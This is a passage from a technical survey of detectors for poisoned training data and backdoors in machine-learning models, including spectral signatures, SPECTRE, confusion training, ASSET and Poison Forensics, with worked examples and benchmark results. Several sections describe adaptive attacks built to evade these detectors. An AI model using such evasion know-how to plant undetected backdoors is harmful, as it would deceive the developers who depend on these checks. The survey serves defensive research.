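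Besides looking for unusual examples, this test changes the training run and checks the effect on the model, which makes it closer to a harm-signal detector. It relies on poisoned examples having wrong labels, so it would probably miss a cluster of clean-label poison.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also used internal representations, but gave each example a score instead of sorting examples into clusters. The score of example i is

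τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is its internal representation, R̄ is the average representation of its class, and v is the direction, of length 1, in which the class varies most. The score is therefore the squared distance from the average along the main direction of variation.

Suppose five photos carry the director's name and the network encodes each as two numbers. The clean photos are at (2, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the poisoned one is at (12, 2). The average is (4, 2). After subtracting it, the photos are at

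(−2, −1), (−2, 1), (−3, 0), (−1, 0) and (8, 0)

They vary far more in the first number than in the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so v = (1, 0). The scores are 4, 4, 9, 1 and 64, and the 64 belongs to the poisoned photo.

The method then removes 1.5 times as many examples as the developer thinks could be poisoned. If the developer thinks at most one photo is poisoned, the method rounds 1.5 up to two and removes the poisoned photo and the clean one that scored 9.

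The original test used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 wrongly labelled images, each with a small mark such as a single coloured pixel. With 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven on the main network design, a true-positive rate of at least 98.6%, though it missed 23 in one test on a second design. With 250 on the main design, it usually found nearly all of them, but in the worst case it missed 57, which is a true-positive rate of 77%. In the main results, a network retrained on the filtered data misclassified marked images about as rarely as one trained without poisoned images.

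The filter discards clean images by design. If the developer allows for 500 poisoned images, the filter discards 750 from the poisoned class, and at least 250 of those are clean, which is 5% of that class's clean images. The developer doesn't know which class is poisoned, so the published algorithm discards 750 images from every class. It therefore discards 7,500 images to find at most 500 poisoned ones, a precision of 6.7% at best. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at 92–93%, so losing the clean training images did little harm there. It could matter more in a dataset where the unusual images are the only examples of something, such as the one photo of an employee with a bandaged face.

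Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the score separates the two groups. If ε is the share of poison in the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, it is enough that

(distance between the two group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

With 10% poison the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and with 1% poison about 24.5σ. The exact constant isn't important, and the score may work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rarer poison needs to stand out more.

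On raw pixels, the method failed even against these simple marks. The researchers' explanation is that training amplifies the trigger, because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label. So their anomaly detector relies on the poison's effect on the network, though it doesn't measure whether that effect is harmful.

### SPECTRE

The main direction of variation may have nothing to do with the poison. Suppose the first number in the internal representation reflects the lighting in a photo, which varies a lot, and the second responds to the trigger:

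| Image | Internal representation | Spectral score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (−6, 1) | 36 | 1 |
| Clean | (−2, −1) | 4 | 1 |
| Clean | (2, −1) | 4 | 1 |
| Clean | (6, 1) | 36 | 1 |
| Poisoned | (0, 5) | 0 | 25 |

The spectral score measures only the lighting, so the poisoned image looks like the most normal of the five. The last column gives the scores after dividing each number by its typical spread among the clean images, about 4.5 for the first number and 1 for the second. After that, the class varies most in the second number, and the poisoned image has by far the highest score.

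A developer doesn't know which images are clean, so they can't calculate the spread of the clean images. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates it with robust statistics, methods designed to be nearly right when a small share of the data is corrupt. When the representation is long (4,096 numbers here), these methods need far more images than a class usually has, so SPECTRE first reduces it to fewer directions. After rescaling, it scores each example on several directions, giving more weight to those along which the examples vary most.

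In the tests, the researchers added images marked with a single pixel to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean images:

| Poisoned images added | Found by spectral signatures | Found by activation clustering | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 (94%) | 375 (75%) | 500 (100%) |
| 250 | 103 (41%) | 54 (22%) | 249 (99.6%) |
| 125 | 0 (0%) | 11 (9%) | 122 (98%) |

Activation clustering did badly even though the researchers specified which cluster held the larger share of poison. Each of the three methods removed one and a half times as many images as had been poisoned. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE discarded about 65 clean images (1.3%), while spectral signatures found no poison and discarded about 188 clean images (3.8%). Removing only clean images increased the backdoor's success rate on marked images from 63% to 83%, because the poison then made up a larger share of the class.

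SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in clean-label attacks that used as few as 62, while the other two methods found at most five. With only 15 poisoned images of any kind, SPECTRE found none, but 15 were too few to create a working backdoor.

Hayase and colleagues got less consistent results when they tested nine more pairs of classes with 125 poisoned images and a trigger that varied from image to image. For three of the pairs, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image. When the poison consisted of dogs labelled as cats, the backdoor's success rate rose from 53% to 67% after filtering. The researchers suspected that the network had merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

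SPECTRE also had mixed results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studied datasets that a program had condensed into small synthetic ones. SPECTRE separated out the poisoned data well on photos of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% on STL10, another image collection.

### Attacks that avoid standing apart

All these detectors depend on the network encoding poisoned examples differently from clean ones of the same class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why early attacks produced this difference. To classify a picture of a truck as a deer, the network has to learn a signal for the trigger that is strong enough to outweigh the truck's own features. The network can also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that doesn't depend on the rest of the picture,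 so training doesn't push it to encode the two groups alike.

Some attacks had already avoided producing this separation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers ran the spectral signatures detector on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. They specified which class the detector should examine and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. For one pair, the detector found almost half of the poisoned images.

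Qi and colleagues set out to test the assumption directly. They compared two adaptive attacks with six older ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images with the attacker's chosen label each time, or about 0.3% of the dataset. In general terms, the adaptive attacks made the network take account of a picture's ordinary content even when the trigger was present, and they varied the trigger so that the poisoned images had less in common. The detectors included SCAn, which also looks for two groups within a class. These are the true-positive rates:

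| Detector | Simple patch attack | Range over six older attacks | Adaptive attack with blended trigger | Adaptive attack with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE's result is the most informative, because SPECTRE had found nearly all the poison in every older attack. Activation clustering was already unreliable on those attacks, finding none of the poison in two and about a third of it in three others. These figures are averages over three runs, so a third could mean that it found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

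Without any defence, the adaptive patch attack worked on 97.5% of the triggered images and the blended attack on 76.5%. After filtering and retraining, they still worked on at least 93% and 62%, respectively.

Spectral signatures discarded 4.2% of clean images when it caught the simple patch attack and 4.5% when it missed the adaptive ones, so its false-positive rate gave little sign of the failure. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 4.2% means discarding about 2,100 clean images along with 147 poisoned ones, a precision of about 7%. SPECTRE's rate of 0.2% on the same attack gives a precision of roughly 60%. When there was no poison, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the data and SPECTRE discarded 1.5%.

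As the researchers made the blended attack harder to detect, SPECTRE's true-positive rate fell from 67% to 0%, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 89% to 74%. The attacks were much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the blending. These results fit the earlier finding that less effective backdoors are harder to find, but a backdoor that works 74% of the time is still a serious threat.

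Some difference between the poisoned and clean images remained even in the adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues could see it when they calculated the best dividing line using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. A detector has to find that line without that knowledge, so the remaining difference may be of little use in practice. Whether poisoned data alone can remove it completely is an open question.

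### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still adapt the older methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models trained on program code, where attacks that poisoned 1% of the data succeeded every time. Newer filters can fail against some adaptive attacks, as TraceGuard did in 2026.

In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a backdoor in the finished model rather than in the training data. Their detector examines only the parameters of the last layer, which turn the network's internal representation into a choice of class. If the network has learned to choose "deer" whenever the trigger is present, the parameters for "deer" may be unusually large or oddly distributed. The detector compares the last layer's parameters with a profile of clean models.

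The researchers tested the detector on more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 20 types of trigger and 12 network designs. It flagged 97.2% of the backdoored models and 0.95% of the clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model.

Yu and colleagues also examined a few models in detail and found that clean and poisoned representations were separate in some and mixed in others, depending on the trigger and the network's design. The last layer could look abnormal even where the representations were mixed, which suggests that an attack can avoid one kind of anomaly and still produce another. But the two rates apply to whole models. The detector can identify the class the backdoor targets, but not the training examples responsible. A developer could use it to check whether a filter had worked, but would need another method to find the poison the filter missed.

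### Trusted examples, and what happens if they are poisoned

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE need no trusted data. They treat the bulk of each class as normal, which works only if most of the class is clean. If an attacker poisoned more than half of a class, a rule that discards the smaller cluster would remove the clean examples and keep the poisoned ones.

Many other defences start from examples that someone has checked. Chen and colleagues objected that some earlier methods assumed the developer had between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images of handwritten digits. The standard training set for that task contains 60,000 images, so a developer with that many verified images could train on those alone.

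A trusted set also has to deserve the trust. How much damage a few poisoned examples do there depends on how the detector uses it. Suppose the detector measures distance from an average, and that a share ε of the set is poison at a distance d from the clean average. The average then moves by

ε × d

With d = 10, poison that makes up 3% of the set moves the average by 0.3, and poison that makes up 30% moves it by 3. This shift makes the detector less likely to flag examples on the poisoned side and more likely to flag clean ones on the other.

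In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the filters learned what was normal from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so an attacker could distort the filters as well as the model. With 3% poison, an attack that exploited this raised the spam classifier's error by only a few percentage points more than one that didn't. With 30% poison, it added 7.5 percentage points of error to a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s, compared with 1.1 for the version that didn't exploit the weakness. A more specialised attack from 2017, also with 30% poison, added 39 points by moving the class averages until one of the filters was useless.

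Detectors that compare each example with its nearest neighbours are more fragile. Five poisoned images in a trusted set of 1,000 barely change its average, but they cause a filter that uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour to accept any number of similar images in the training data. Similarly, a single "killjoy" in the training text made negative selection treat "llj" as normal.

The same problem affects thresholds. Chen and colleagues recommend using any available trusted data to learn how distinct the two clusters are in a clean class. The score for handwritten zeros was 0.08 when the class was clean and 0.21 when it was poisoned. A developer whose trusted zeros contained the same poison would take 0.21 as normal and not investigate.

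## Experiments with detectors that look for harm

Most harm-signal detectors also need trusted data, but they use it to check how the model behaves rather than to score how odd an example looks. They differ mainly in whether the developer measures the bad effect before accepting an example, waits for it to happen, or changes the training run to provoke it. Grouping them as harm-signal detectors is again an interpretation.

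### Measuring harm before accepting an example

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, with junk emails full of ordinary words. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate emails.

Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests every candidate email before the filter learns from it:

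1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing pool for training, and 50 for checking.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many of the 50 each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter clearly worse.

The tiny training set acts as an amplifier. One email among 21 can visibly change a filter, whereas one among 10,000 usually can't.

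In a preliminary test, RONI caught every attack email across seven versions of the attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. A threshold could be set between those figures, but ordinary examples can still do measurable damage in such a small set-up. The test didn't include legitimate emails as candidates, so it doesn't show how many RONI would reject.

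RONI failed against attacks meant to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues explain that the harm may not appear in the emails available for checking.

A backdoor has the same advantage. Nelson's group didn't test one, but the spam filter with the code KX-41 shows what would happen. That filter blocks an email if x₁ (wording) + w·x₂ (code) is above 0, and poisoned emails push w from 0 to −2. If none of the 50 checking emails contains the code, each has the score

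x₁ + w × 0 = x₁

whatever the value of w. With made-up error counts, the developer would see this:

| Added to the training data | Errors on the 50 checking emails | Spam with KX-41 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | Blocked |
| One email stuffed with ordinary words | 12 | Blocked |
| Twenty emails that plant the backdoor | 5 | Gets through |

Adding spam with the code to the checking set would expose the backdoor, but the developer would have to know the code. Even then, testing one email at a time might not work. If each poisoned email moves w by −0.1, the first lowers the score of spam with the code to 0.9, which the filter still blocks. The filter starts to let that spam through only at the tenth poisoned email, and a random draw of 20 emails from a pool of 10,000 will rarely contain even one other poisoned email.

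### Tracing an incident back to its cause

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) start from harm that has already happened, a specific input that the model got wrong. They look for groups of training examples that caused the error, because poisoning usually works only with many examples. When they scored examples individually with influence functions, precision and the true-positive rate both stayed below 69% on a simple CIFAR-10 attack. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

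Their own method works by elimination:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot it.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar estimated changes.
3. Train the model further so that it unlearns one cluster, then run the misclassified input again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, set that cluster aside as innocent.
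5. Split the remaining examples and repeat, until there is nothing left to set aside.

Step 4 compares the loss, which measures how poorly the model's output fits a label, before and after unlearning. Here the label is the wrong answer that the attacker wanted, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the model's confidence in it. Suppose a face-recognition system is 90% confident that a stranger in reading glasses is the director. After it unlearns cluster A, its confidence is 93%:

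−ln 0.90 ≈ 0.105 ≥ −ln 0.93 ≈ 0.073

Cluster A is therefore benign. Confidence can rise because the poison makes up a larger share of the remaining data. If unlearning cluster B reduces the confidence to 10%, the loss rises to about 2.3, and the search continues inside B.

The researchers tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 incidents for each. Some were clean-label attacks with no trigger, which aim to change the model's answer on a single unaltered image. Average precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8% and the true-positive rate from 96.8% to 99.9%. A trace took two minutes with 762 face photos and about three and a half hours with 2.6 million.

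High precision matters because the evidence may point to a particular data supplier. In the simplest CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the images were poisoned. The reported rates imply that the method found about 4,945 of 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones.

Among attacks with wrong labels, the method missed the most poison when the trigger was a real pair of glasses. Removing only the missed photos and repeating the attack lowered its success by just 0.08 percentage points, while removing the same number of poisoned photos at random lowered it by 1.02 points. The method had mostly missed photos that contributed little to the backdoor, which is a fairly benign failure for a detector that looks for harm.

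Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extend the idea to models that many participants train together without pooling their data. Their method, FLForensics, which they tested on five datasets, starts from a misclassified input and traces the error to the participants who caused it. They developed it partly because defences applied during training often work poorly when participants' data differ greatly, which makes unusual data a poor sign of bad intent.

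All such tracing can begin only after someone has been harmed. By the time the developer investigates the reading glasses, a stranger has already been inside the building. An animal can survive losing the few cells that set off an immune response, but an attacker may have wanted only a single incident.

Shan and colleagues' method also requires someone to notice the error, because it assumes that the developer has both the exact input and the wrong output. But if a backdoored comment filter passes one abusive comment, the error looks like any other. The method is also meant to find only the poison behind the incident under investigation, so a second backdoor in the same data could remain.

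In return, tracing can reveal which supplier or server let the poison in. It also covers cases that no earlier filter could, such as an attacker breaking into a server and changing the data after the filter has run. Shan and colleagues argue that tracing deters attackers too, because they have to evade it every time while the investigator needs to succeed only once.

### Poison that the model learns too quickly

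A backdoor affects training before anyone triggers it. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used each of nine attacks separately to poison 10% of CIFAR-10, then compared the loss on clean and poisoned images. The loss fell faster on poisoned images for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Stronger attacks made it fall faster. A trigger is a simpler clue to the label than the shape of the object in the image.

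The difference fades as training continues, because the model eventually fits the clean images too. For the first 20 of 100 passes, anti-backdoor learning therefore reverses training on any image whose loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to about 61% confidence in the label. Clean images tend to stay near that level, while poisoned ones usually drop well below it. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the other 80 passes, it trains in reverse on that 1% and normally on the rest, so that the model unlearns the connection between trigger and label.

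Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the undefended models. The most resistant attack still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

The method is a weak detector by design. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and it isolates 500, its true-positive rate can't exceed 10%. It needs only a sample that is pure enough to unlearn from, which depends on how many images are poisoned. If the attacker poisons only 150, at least 350 of the 500 isolated images are clean, and unlearning trains the model to get those clean images wrong.

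Anti-backdoor learning doesn't fit either family well. It isolates the examples a model learns fastest and fits best. Fast learning is an effect on the model, but not in itself a bad one, since a clear photo of a common object is also easy to learn. It is also unusual behaviour, but some anomaly detectors look for the opposite. One filter that Koh and colleagues tested discards the examples a model fits worst.

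### Confusion training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that developers should interfere with training much more. An attacker loses control of the data after delivering it, so the developer has what they call a "home field" advantage. The model used for detection doesn't have to be accurate, and the developer can train it in whatever way best separates poisoned from clean examples. Their method, confusion training, deliberately ruins the model's ordinary knowledge:

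1. Train a model normally on the untrusted data, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Take a small set of trusted examples and give each a random wrong label, choosing new labels at every step.
3. Continue training on untrusted and mislabelled examples together, with much more weight on the mislabelled ones.
4. Discard the untrusted examples that the model now fits worst, and repeat the procedure on the rest, which should contain a higher share of poison.
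5. Flag the examples whose given labels the final model still predicts, but only in classes that a separate test marks as suspicious.

The loss in step 3 is

[loss on untrusted examples + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled examples] / λ

so with λ = 20, for example, the mislabelled examples get 95% of the weight. They destroy the model's ability to recognise a deer by its shape. They contain no triggers, so they leave the link between trigger and label mostly intact.

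The spam filter example shows why this works. If the wording has its own weight, a, the filter labels an email as spam when a·x₁ + w·x₂ > 0. Normal training on the poisoned emails gives a = 1 and w = −2. Confusion training pushes a to −1, because with only two labels a wrong label is always the opposite one. It leaves w at −2 because no trusted email contains the code.

| Email in the untrusted data | Given label | Score before | Score after | Label predicted after | Flagged? |
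|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, no code | Spam | 1 | −1 | Not spam | No |
| Legitimate, no code | Not spam | −1 | 1 | Spam | No |
| Innocent wording, with KX-41 | Not spam | −3 | −1 | Not spam | Yes |

The filter now gets every ordinary email wrong, and only the code still leads to the given label. The same thing would happen if the company's own help desk had added the code. Confusion training therefore can't be used to tell whether an attacker or the help desk added it, unless the trusted set includes some help-desk replies. With those replies included, the wrong labels would also undo the link between the help desk's code and "not spam", and the method would pass those emails.

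Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign photos, mostly using as little poison as each attack needed. They counted an attack as detected when the true-positive rate exceeded 80%. STRIP, in the table below, provokes an effect as confusion training does, but by disturbing the input and checking whether the model's answer changes less than it should.

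| Detector | CIFAR-10 attacks detected (of 11) | Lowest true-positive rate | Traffic-sign attacks detected (of 9) | Lowest true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5 | 1% | 5 | 43% |
| Activation clustering | 4 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| SCAn | 8 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 10 | 78% | 4 | 0% |
| STRIP | 5 | 0.5% | 3 | 3% |
| Confusion training | 11 | 96% | 9 | 94% |

SPECTRE nearly matched confusion training on CIFAR-10 but found none of the poison in four of the traffic-sign attacks. STRIP's results show that provoking an effect isn't enough to detect poison, because the method relies on the trigger dominating the rest of the picture, and many triggers don't.

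The trigger worked less than 4% of the time in models retrained after confusion training. In the same tests, five of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks still worked at least 95% of the time after anti-backdoor learning.

The false-positive rate was at most 3.5% during attacks and 2.2% on clean CIFAR-10. If an attacker poisons 0.3% of the images, a false-positive rate of 3.5% means that only about 8% of flagged images are poisoned. The method did much better on ImageNet's 1.3 million photos. With 1% poison, it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, so about 91% of flagged images were poisoned. It also worked on a dataset of malicious and harmless software, with true-positive rates above 99% and a false-positive rate of 3%.

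These results depend on having a suitable network and enough trusted data. Two of the four network designs the researchers tried often failed, apparently because they were harder to train. The main tests used 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, confusion training still caught most of the poisoned images, but it flagged 12.5% of the images in a clean dataset and up to 21.4% of clean images during attacks.

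### ASSET

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also uses a small trusted set, but it alternates between two opposing training steps instead of scrambling labels. The first step makes the model's scores for the different classes more alike on trusted examples, and the second makes them less alike on untrusted examples. Clean untrusted examples resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them, while only the second step affects the poisoned examples.

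One measure of flatness is the variance of the k class scores:

loss = (1/k) × sum of (score − average score)²

If an image has scores of 1, 1 and 1 for three classes, the loss is 0. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 have an average of 2, so the loss is (9 + 1 + 4) / 3 ≈ 4.7, and the image is more suspicious. Because this measure doesn't use labels, ASSET can check unlabelled data. When labels are available, the second step instead pushes the outputs away from the labels, which gives good results faster.

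The simple version fails when poison is rare, because clean examples then dominate the second step. ASSET therefore runs a smaller detector inside the main one to find the most suspicious examples in each batch, using the outputs of a model trained normally on the poisoned data. It applies the second step only to those examples. To set the final threshold, the method puts aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the other half, and flags whatever lies far outside the curve. This assumes that at most half the data is poisoned.

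On CIFAR-10, ASSET found between 90.7% and 100% of the poison in each of seven attacks, with an average false-positive rate of 1.5%. Confusion training, with the same 1,000 trusted images, found at least 95% in six of them and none in the seventh. The seventh was a clean-label attack that used only 25 poisoned images and a trigger that imitates the natural features of the target class. If the trigger overlaps with those features, erasing what the model has learned about them also erases the trigger. The best of the other six detectors found 12% of the poison in this attack. ASSET found 92%, or 23 of the 25 images, but also wrongly flagged about 170 clean ones.

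Pan and colleagues also varied the amount of poison. For an attack that blends a faint pattern over the whole image, the number of poisoned images left in CIFAR-10 after filtering was:

| Poisoned images | Missed by confusion training | Missed by ASSET |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 500 | 16 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 33 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3,659 | 13 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 8 |

The researchers suspect that confusion training failed at high poisoning rates because its developers had tuned its settings for small amounts of poison. This weakness is less serious than it looks, because few attackers can replace half a dataset.

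ASSET's advantage was greatest outside ordinary training. In three attacks on a model that learned from unlabelled images, it found 91–97% of the poison, while the best of the competing methods adapted to this setting averaged 26%. Confusion training can't run on unlabelled images because it needs labels to scramble. In each of four attacks on the fine-tuning of an existing model, ASSET found at least 95% of the poison. The researchers noticed that clean and poisoned images overlap more in the internal representations of fine-tuned models, which makes it harder to find the poison by looking for outliers.

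### The silent-backdoor objection

The main objection to detectors that look for harm is that a backdoor does no harm until someone supplies the trigger. This objection applies to both RONI and Poison Forensics.

But the objection doesn't hold for methods that control the training run. Confusion training found at least 94% of the poison in each of 20 set-ups without being given a triggered input. A backdoor is silent only in that the finished model behaves normally on normal inputs. For the attack to work, the model must be able to learn a link between trigger and output, and a developer can change the training so that the model keeps this link but loses ordinary ones.

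It's less clear that the resulting signal indicates harm. Confusion training detects features that predict a label and that the trusted examples don't account for. A harmless help-desk code meets that description, and so might a legitimate topic missing from the trusted set. The sharp rise in false positives with only 250 trusted images fits this reading. Qi and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller set approximating clean data less well.

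ASSET also depends on trusted data, because its two steps cancel out only for examples like the trusted ones. Both methods are therefore partly anomaly detectors. They compare how the model responds to examples under unusual training, which is more informative than comparing how the examples look, but they still use trusted data to define what is normal.

A method can also provoke the wrong effect, as confusion training did with the trigger that imitated natural features. Pan and colleagues point out that a perfect detector must exist for any poison that never occurs naturally in clean data. This follows from the formula for the lowest possible error, but the formula doesn't provide a way to find the detector from 1,000 trusted images. It also doesn't guarantee that a perfect detector exists if the attacker chooses a trigger that does occur naturally.

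### Attackers who know the detector

The designers of these methods tested them against adaptive attacks, with mixed results. Poison Forensics resisted them best. The most effective of four countermeasures against it reduced its precision and true-positive rate by less than four percentage points.

The researchers tested confusion training against two attacks. The first makes the backdoor depend on a picture's ordinary content, and the second uses a trigger that adds no artificial pattern. The true-positive rate fell to 86.6% for the first and 83.6% for the second. After filtering and retraining, the attacks worked 5.7% and 7.2% of the time, respectively. The researchers warn that their method has no guarantee and that their analysis may help others design stronger attacks.

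In a harder test of ASSET, the attacker knew the trusted examples and the design of every network involved, and altered the poison to look clean to the detector. ASSET's true-positive rate fell to between 36% and 98%, depending on the attack. But altering the poison also made it less effective. Three of the seven backdoors worked less than half the time even without a defence, and only one still worked more than half the time after filtering.

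Pan and colleagues were able to reduce that one to 3% by using the flagged images to make the model unlearn the backdoor. But unlearning makes false positives more harmful. When the attacker had caused ASSET to flag 37% of the clean images, unlearning lowered the model's accuracy from 94% to 71%.

Attackers who knew the method but not the network designs did much worse, and ASSET found at least 83% of their poison. But in one of those tests, it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

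## Both kinds of detector on the same image benchmarks

Researchers obtained the detection rates in the last two sections with different attacks, amounts of poison and trusted data, so those rates can't rank the detectors. A fair comparison has to hold at least five things fixed:

- The attack. ASSET caught one clean-label attack that confusion training missed completely.
- The share of poison. Spectral signatures went from finding most of the poison to finding none as Hayase and colleagues reduced the amount.
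- The clean data available. Some detectors need none, while others need thousands of trusted images.
- The false-positive rate. Any detector can catch more poison by flagging more images. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which covers models trained on images with captions, therefore reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches every poisoned pair.
- The computing cost. Few developers could afford to train as many models as Khaddaj and colleagues did.

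Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and concluded that differences in set-up make fair comparison nearly impossible. Those papers rarely report running times, and most don't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

### Nine detectors on the same attacks

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) held the first three things nearly fixed. They ran nine detectors on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Poison usually made up 1% or 5% of the data, and each detector that needs trusted images got 30 per class. SPECTRE needs none, but the researchers gave it the class under attack and the number of poisoned images.

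Their own detector, SCR, tries to rebuild each image's internal representation as a mixture of trusted images from the same class, and examines what is left over:

r = h − (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …)

Here h is the image's representation, h₁, h₂ and so on are the trusted images' representations, and the weights α are positive or zero and add up to 1. Suppose the trusted images are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The closest mixture to an image at (3, 2) is one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. That mixture is (3, 0), so the remainder is (0, 2). Subtracting the class average, (2, 0), would instead leave (1, 2), which includes some ordinary variation.

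SCR then searches each class for a direction that many remainders share. If the shift along that direction is much larger than in the median class, SCR flags the images that lie far along it.

Its average true-positive rate was between 99.7% and 99.9% on the three image sets, with false-positive rates of 0.2–2.0%. Every competing detector fell below 80% on at least one attack in each set. SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the sets.

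The shared direction was essential. When the researchers scored images by the size of the remainder alone, the true-positive rate fell to 70% on CIFAR-10, 16% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. So an image's distance from normal was a poor guide to whether it was poisoned, and knowing that many images deviated in the same way helped much more. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that an effective attack needs examples that reinforce one another.

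Confusion training averaged 80% on CIFAR-10 and found no poison in two of the twelve attacks, although it had succeeded against all eleven attacks in Qi and colleagues' own comparison. Having fewer trusted images here can't easily explain the two complete failures, because confusion training had caught most of the poison with even fewer. The settings or the attacks may have suited it less well.

### Resemblance to known poison

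*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gives the detector confirmed examples of the attack as well as clean examples. This approach is close to Janeway's theory and fits neither family of detector.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE starts from 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar each remaining image is to the verified ones. The estimated probability of poison is

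g = [sum over poisoned examples of exp(τ × similarity)] / [sum over all verified examples of exp(τ × similarity)]

where τ controls how much the most similar examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if g is at least 0.5. With τ = 13, an image whose similarity is 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all twenty clean ones gets

2e^10.4 / (2e^10.4 + 20e^6.5) ≈ 0.83

and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were only 0.6, g would be about 0.27 and the image would stay.

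The researchers tested three clean-label attacks without triggers, each at three strengths and with 500 poisoned images. SAGE found 480 to 500 of the poisoned images on average, and removed 769 to 995 images in total. EPIC, which drops examples with isolated gradients, removed about 40% of the dataset in one attack but found fewer than 60 poisoned images. Removing that many images at random would have removed about 200 of the poisoned ones.

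SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. It reduced one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 13%, but the other three still worked 27–46% of the time. Activation clustering reduced the first backdoor's success rate to 4% and barely affected the others. FLARE, which looks for unusual clusters across all the network's layers, reduced all four rates to about 10% or less, but left the model only 46–55% accurate.

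Training SAGE's network takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images takes another four minutes. Finding the verified examples may take much longer. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who picks images at random has to inspect about 200 to come across two poisoned ones, and has to recognise them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of this kind of poison.

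The choice of clean examples also matters. SAGE wrongly removed about 180–220 images when the examples were spread evenly over the classes, and about 1,500–2,200 when they were drawn at random.

### Imbalanced data

Most benchmarks have classes of equal size, unlike most real datasets. *RPP* compares 13 detectors on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class is up to 200 times as large as each of the other nine. The attacker gives images from the small classes the large class's label.

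RPP, the paper's own detector, adds random noise to an image and records how much the model's class probabilities change. A trigger should hold the answer steady, so RPP flags images whose probabilities change unusually little. It sets the threshold using n trusted images and a chosen error rate α. In theory, the false-positive rate is at most

α + 1/(n + 1) = 0.05 + 1/101 ≈ 6.0%

with the paper's usual settings. The bound held in a separate check on clean images. In the main comparison, however, the average false-positive rate was about 9% on balanced data and 13% at an imbalance of 100 to 1. The bound assumes that the trusted images and the clean training images are interchangeable. A likely explanation is that the model had trained only on the latter, which would make its answers to them steadier.

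The paper also states a detection guarantee. RPP is supposed to catch every trigger whose size ‖δ‖ is at least

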